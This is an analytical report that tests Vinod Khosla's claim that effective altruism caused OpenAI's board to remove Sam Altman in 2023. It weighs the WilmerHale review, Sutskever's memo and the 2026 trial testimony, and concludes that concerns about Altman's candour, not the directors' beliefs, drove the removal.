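On Slashdot, a technology discussion site, one reader called Khosla "just a rich dude trying to make sure he gets a return". Another answered that an obvious profit motive "doesn't make him wrong" and that people should judge his arguments on their merits. A third thought motives should count for something, especially when venture capitalists are promoting an agenda.

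The second reader was right about most of the op-ed. Anyone can consider whether free AI doctors would be worth some risk without knowing what Khosla owned. But Khosla also made a claim about why four people had voted as they did, and he gave no evidence for it in the public passages. Readers had to take his word for it, so it mattered that his firm had billions of dollars at risk. He had disclosed his interest, which was fair to readers but didn't make up for the missing evidence.

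Another reader answered Khosla's praise of founders by citing Adam Neumann, the WeWork co-founder whose backers at SoftBank lost billions. The most sensible comment was probably that it was pointless to choose a side until the reasons for the removal came out.

The Scientific American opinion essay *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* named Khosla as one of the Silicon Valley "potentates" who had disliked the board's decision, and said "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" had defanged a nonprofit. That exaggerates Khosla's part, since the staff's threat to resign did far more to bring Altman back. But the essay's main complaint doesn't depend on a conspiracy. A charity's board made a decision it was entitled to make, and within five days people with no vote had helped to reverse it. Even if Khosla is right about AI risk, this is a problem for anyone who relied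 on the nonprofit board to restrain investors.

### Reactions to the crisis in general

Hoffman spoke at the same Fortune conference as Khosla on 12 December 2023. As Robison reported, he called Altman's removal "a failure of board governance" and was glad to have him back. Like Khosla, he criticized the board, but in the remarks Robison quotes he didn't blame effective altruism or the directors' beliefs. He also said people needed to pay attention to AI's risks, though he thought it more important not to "fumble the future".

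Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions of dollars to EA-linked nonprofits and AI start-ups, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary, EA-motivated governance was, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". While Khosla thought the directors had misused their power, Tallinn worried that it had proved so weak, which is an argument for outside regulation rather than for trusting founders.

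Khosla was not the only commentator to describe the crisis in religious terms. Crooked Timber's *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* traced part of it to a mixture of science fiction and faith in the Singularity, the idea that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world. That comparison includes OpenAI itself, whereas Khosla applied the word "religion" only to the directors who had removed its chief executive.

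### The evidence that effective altruism mattered

Khosla was right that effective altruism was represented on the board, since Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement. Obsolete counted 87 mentions of Toner and 24 of McCauley on the movement's main online forum, and rejected a claim OpenAI had made before the crisis that none of its directors were effective altruists.

The evidence for Khosla's claim is weaker if he meant all four directors who voted for the removal. Semafor had reported that D'Angelo also had "deep ties" to EA, but it had little evidence. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds the EA-aligned foundation Open Philanthropy. D'Angelo also sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and was said to share some of the movement's concerns about AI. Obsolete found no mention of him on the forum, and none of the long-time effective altruists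 its author asked thought he was one. Semafor called Sutskever's views on AI "generally sympathetic" to EA, to which Obsolete replied that Alan Turing had also worried about superintelligent machines.

A dispute about Toner's research is somewhat better evidence for Khosla's account. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to push her out.

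The episode doesn't show that Toner's beliefs drove Altman's removal, though an investor could reasonably object to a director who praised a competitor in print. If her account is true, the paper mattered because Altman then lied to try to get her off the board, and any board would object to that. Sutskever had also been willing to see Toner go, so he can hardly have voted against Altman a few weeks later out of loyalty to her or her movement.

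The most striking evidence for Khosla's account is a remark Toner made after the removal. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in even more direct words, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. To an investor this must have sounded like fanaticism. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

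Toner's answer fits the directors' duty to the mission, but she gave it after the vote. It suggests that she would accept very serious consequences to stand by the decision, but it doesn't explain why she made it. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the removal, found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

Sutskever also testified that the board had held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the idea. Toner disputed this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, saying that she hadn't made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to recall the other directors as supporting a merger. Both agree that the call took place. A plan to hand OpenAI to a more safety-minded rival would have helped Khosla's case, but Sutskever described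 the talks as extremely brief, and they too came after the removal.

### What the directors said

The directors said on 17 November that they had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). They gave no examples, so people, including Khosla, supplied their own explanations.

Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as chief executive two days later, checked its reasoning before he took the job. Shear (2023) wrote on 20 November that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". This did not rule out a more general disagreement, but Shear said in a later interview that he saw no significant difference between Altman's views and the board's on how dangerous AI was or how soon it would arrive.

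Shear also wrote that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. This is hard to reconcile with Khosla's account, because directors who wanted to hold back AI on principle had little reason to promise their new chief executive that he could keep selling it. Shear was relying on what the directors told him, but his post was public by the time the op-ed appeared, or very soon after.

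Toner gave her fullest account in May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to the directors. As an example, she said they learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* also quotes her as saying that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

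These examples vary in strength, and neither concerns effective altruism. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular, so a chief executive could have failed to mention it without meaning to deceive. The complaint about the startup fund is more serious, because directors need to know about one another's interests to judge conflicts.

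Toner had an obvious reason to say the board removed Altman for lying to it, because that is easier to defend than removing him out of fear of the technology. Her account therefore needs support from people who didn't share her position, or from documents written before anyone had to defend the decision.

### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the removal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the previous board and Altman. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers and partners as causes. It also found that the previous board's public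 statement had accurately described its reasons.

This is the most direct evidence against Khosla. If the directors had acted because they believed AI was moving dangerously fast, that belief should have shown up as a concern about the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chair, also said the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

The review gave more support to Khosla's view of the directors' competence. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings give some support to Khosla's claim at the December conference that the directors were "misinformed", but no support to his claim there that they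 were following "the wrong religion".

OpenAI never released the full report, and Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The new directors also had reason to welcome the finding that Altman was not removed over product safety, since they had inherited a company that sold AI products. Toner and the new board were on opposite sides, but neither had much to gain from saying that fear of AI was the cause, so their agreement that it wasn't is weaker evidence than it looks.

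### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's 52-page memo about Altman is better evidence because he wrote it before the removal and never meant it for the public. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The sections that lawyers discussed in the deposition are mostly about management: conflicting promises about how research would be run, quarrels between executives, and retaliation against Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for criticising Altman. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who had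 asked him to put the evidence together.

Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, made the case for removal with material from the chief technology officer, probably at the request of Quora's founder. Toner and McCauley agreed with the case but don't seem to have started it. In May 2026 Sutskever told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said in his deposition that he had waited until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures during 2023 produced that majority. On this account, Toner and McCauley, the two EA directors, mattered because they were independent of Altman rather than because of their beliefs about AI.

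Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked Murati's claims with the other people involved before using them in his memo, because "it didn't occur to me". For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour, based on what Murati said an OpenAI executive had told her. He didn't know of any other director who had checked such claims. He said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters", and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Khosla had complained that people with "fancy titles" didn't understand how start-ups work. The criticism of the board's inexperience holds up fairly well, but it applies at least as much to Sutskever, one of the founders Khosla would normally trust.

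The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The magazine's reporters called them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei ran a competitor by then, so his notes warrant more caution than Murati's evidence.

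### The trial testimony

Several of the people involved testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, in court or in recorded depositions. According to Fortune (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

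Murati's testimony counts for more because she had no known ties to EA and had pressed the board to explain itself or resign. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She had wanted OpenAI to survive and had helped to reverse Altman's removal, yet she described the behaviour that the directors gave as their reason for removing him.

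SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy. On 18 May the jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had misled anyone.

The trial also wasn't designed to test Khosla's theory. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear that Altman was dishonest, and the judge kept existential risk out of the case. OpenAI's lawyer did explore something close to the theory in Sutskever's deposition, when she asked about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy and about the family ties between Holden Karnofsky, whom she linked to that foundation, and the Amodeis at Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection, and nothing he said suggested it influenced the vote.

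### Where candour and safety overlap

Even if the board removed Altman over honesty, AI risk can't be ruled out as a factor, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working.

Sutskever gave a more specific example in his memo, accusing Altman of lying to Murati about whether OpenAI's legal chief thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. The allegation rests on what Murati told Sutskever, who conceded in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

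If the allegation is true, it can be a complaint about both candour and safety. A bank's directors would object to a chief executive who misreported an audit even if no money was missing. Similarly, OpenAI's directors could lose trust in Altman over a safety review without believing that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. This would explain how WilmerHale could rule out product safety as the cause of his firing while Toner complained about safety processes.

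A director wouldn't need to be an effective altruist to object to a false statement about a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept such a statement even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He based this standard on ordinary nonprofit practice. He was paid $1,500 an hour, and his testimony doesn't help to establish the allegation because he was asked to assume it was true.

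EA may still have affected how much the dishonesty mattered to Toner and McCauley. Someone who thinks AI could end in catastrophe will want a very trustworthy person in charge of it and will be less willing to overlook small deceptions in return for good results. The New Yorker reported that some directors took the memos to mean that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". McCauley testified that she had doubted the nonprofit board's control over the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

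A more defensible version of Khosla's claim is that effective altruism was one cause of the removal. The removal needed all four votes, so this version holds if Toner's or McCauley's beliefs about AI decided her vote. Nobody can say whether either would have voted differently without those beliefs. But D'Angelo and Sutskever reached the same decision without belonging to the movement, and belief in catastrophic risk can't by itself explain a quarrel with Altman, who had publicly endorsed that belief. The complaint about Altman came from people who worked with him.

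### What Khosla has said since

Khosla did not change his account as this evidence came out. He attacked the board's effective altruists again in September 2024, six months after WilmerHale's findings became public and more than three months after Toner's account did. He does not appear to have commented publicly on Sutskever's memo or on Toner, McCauley and Murati's 2026 testimony about the removal.
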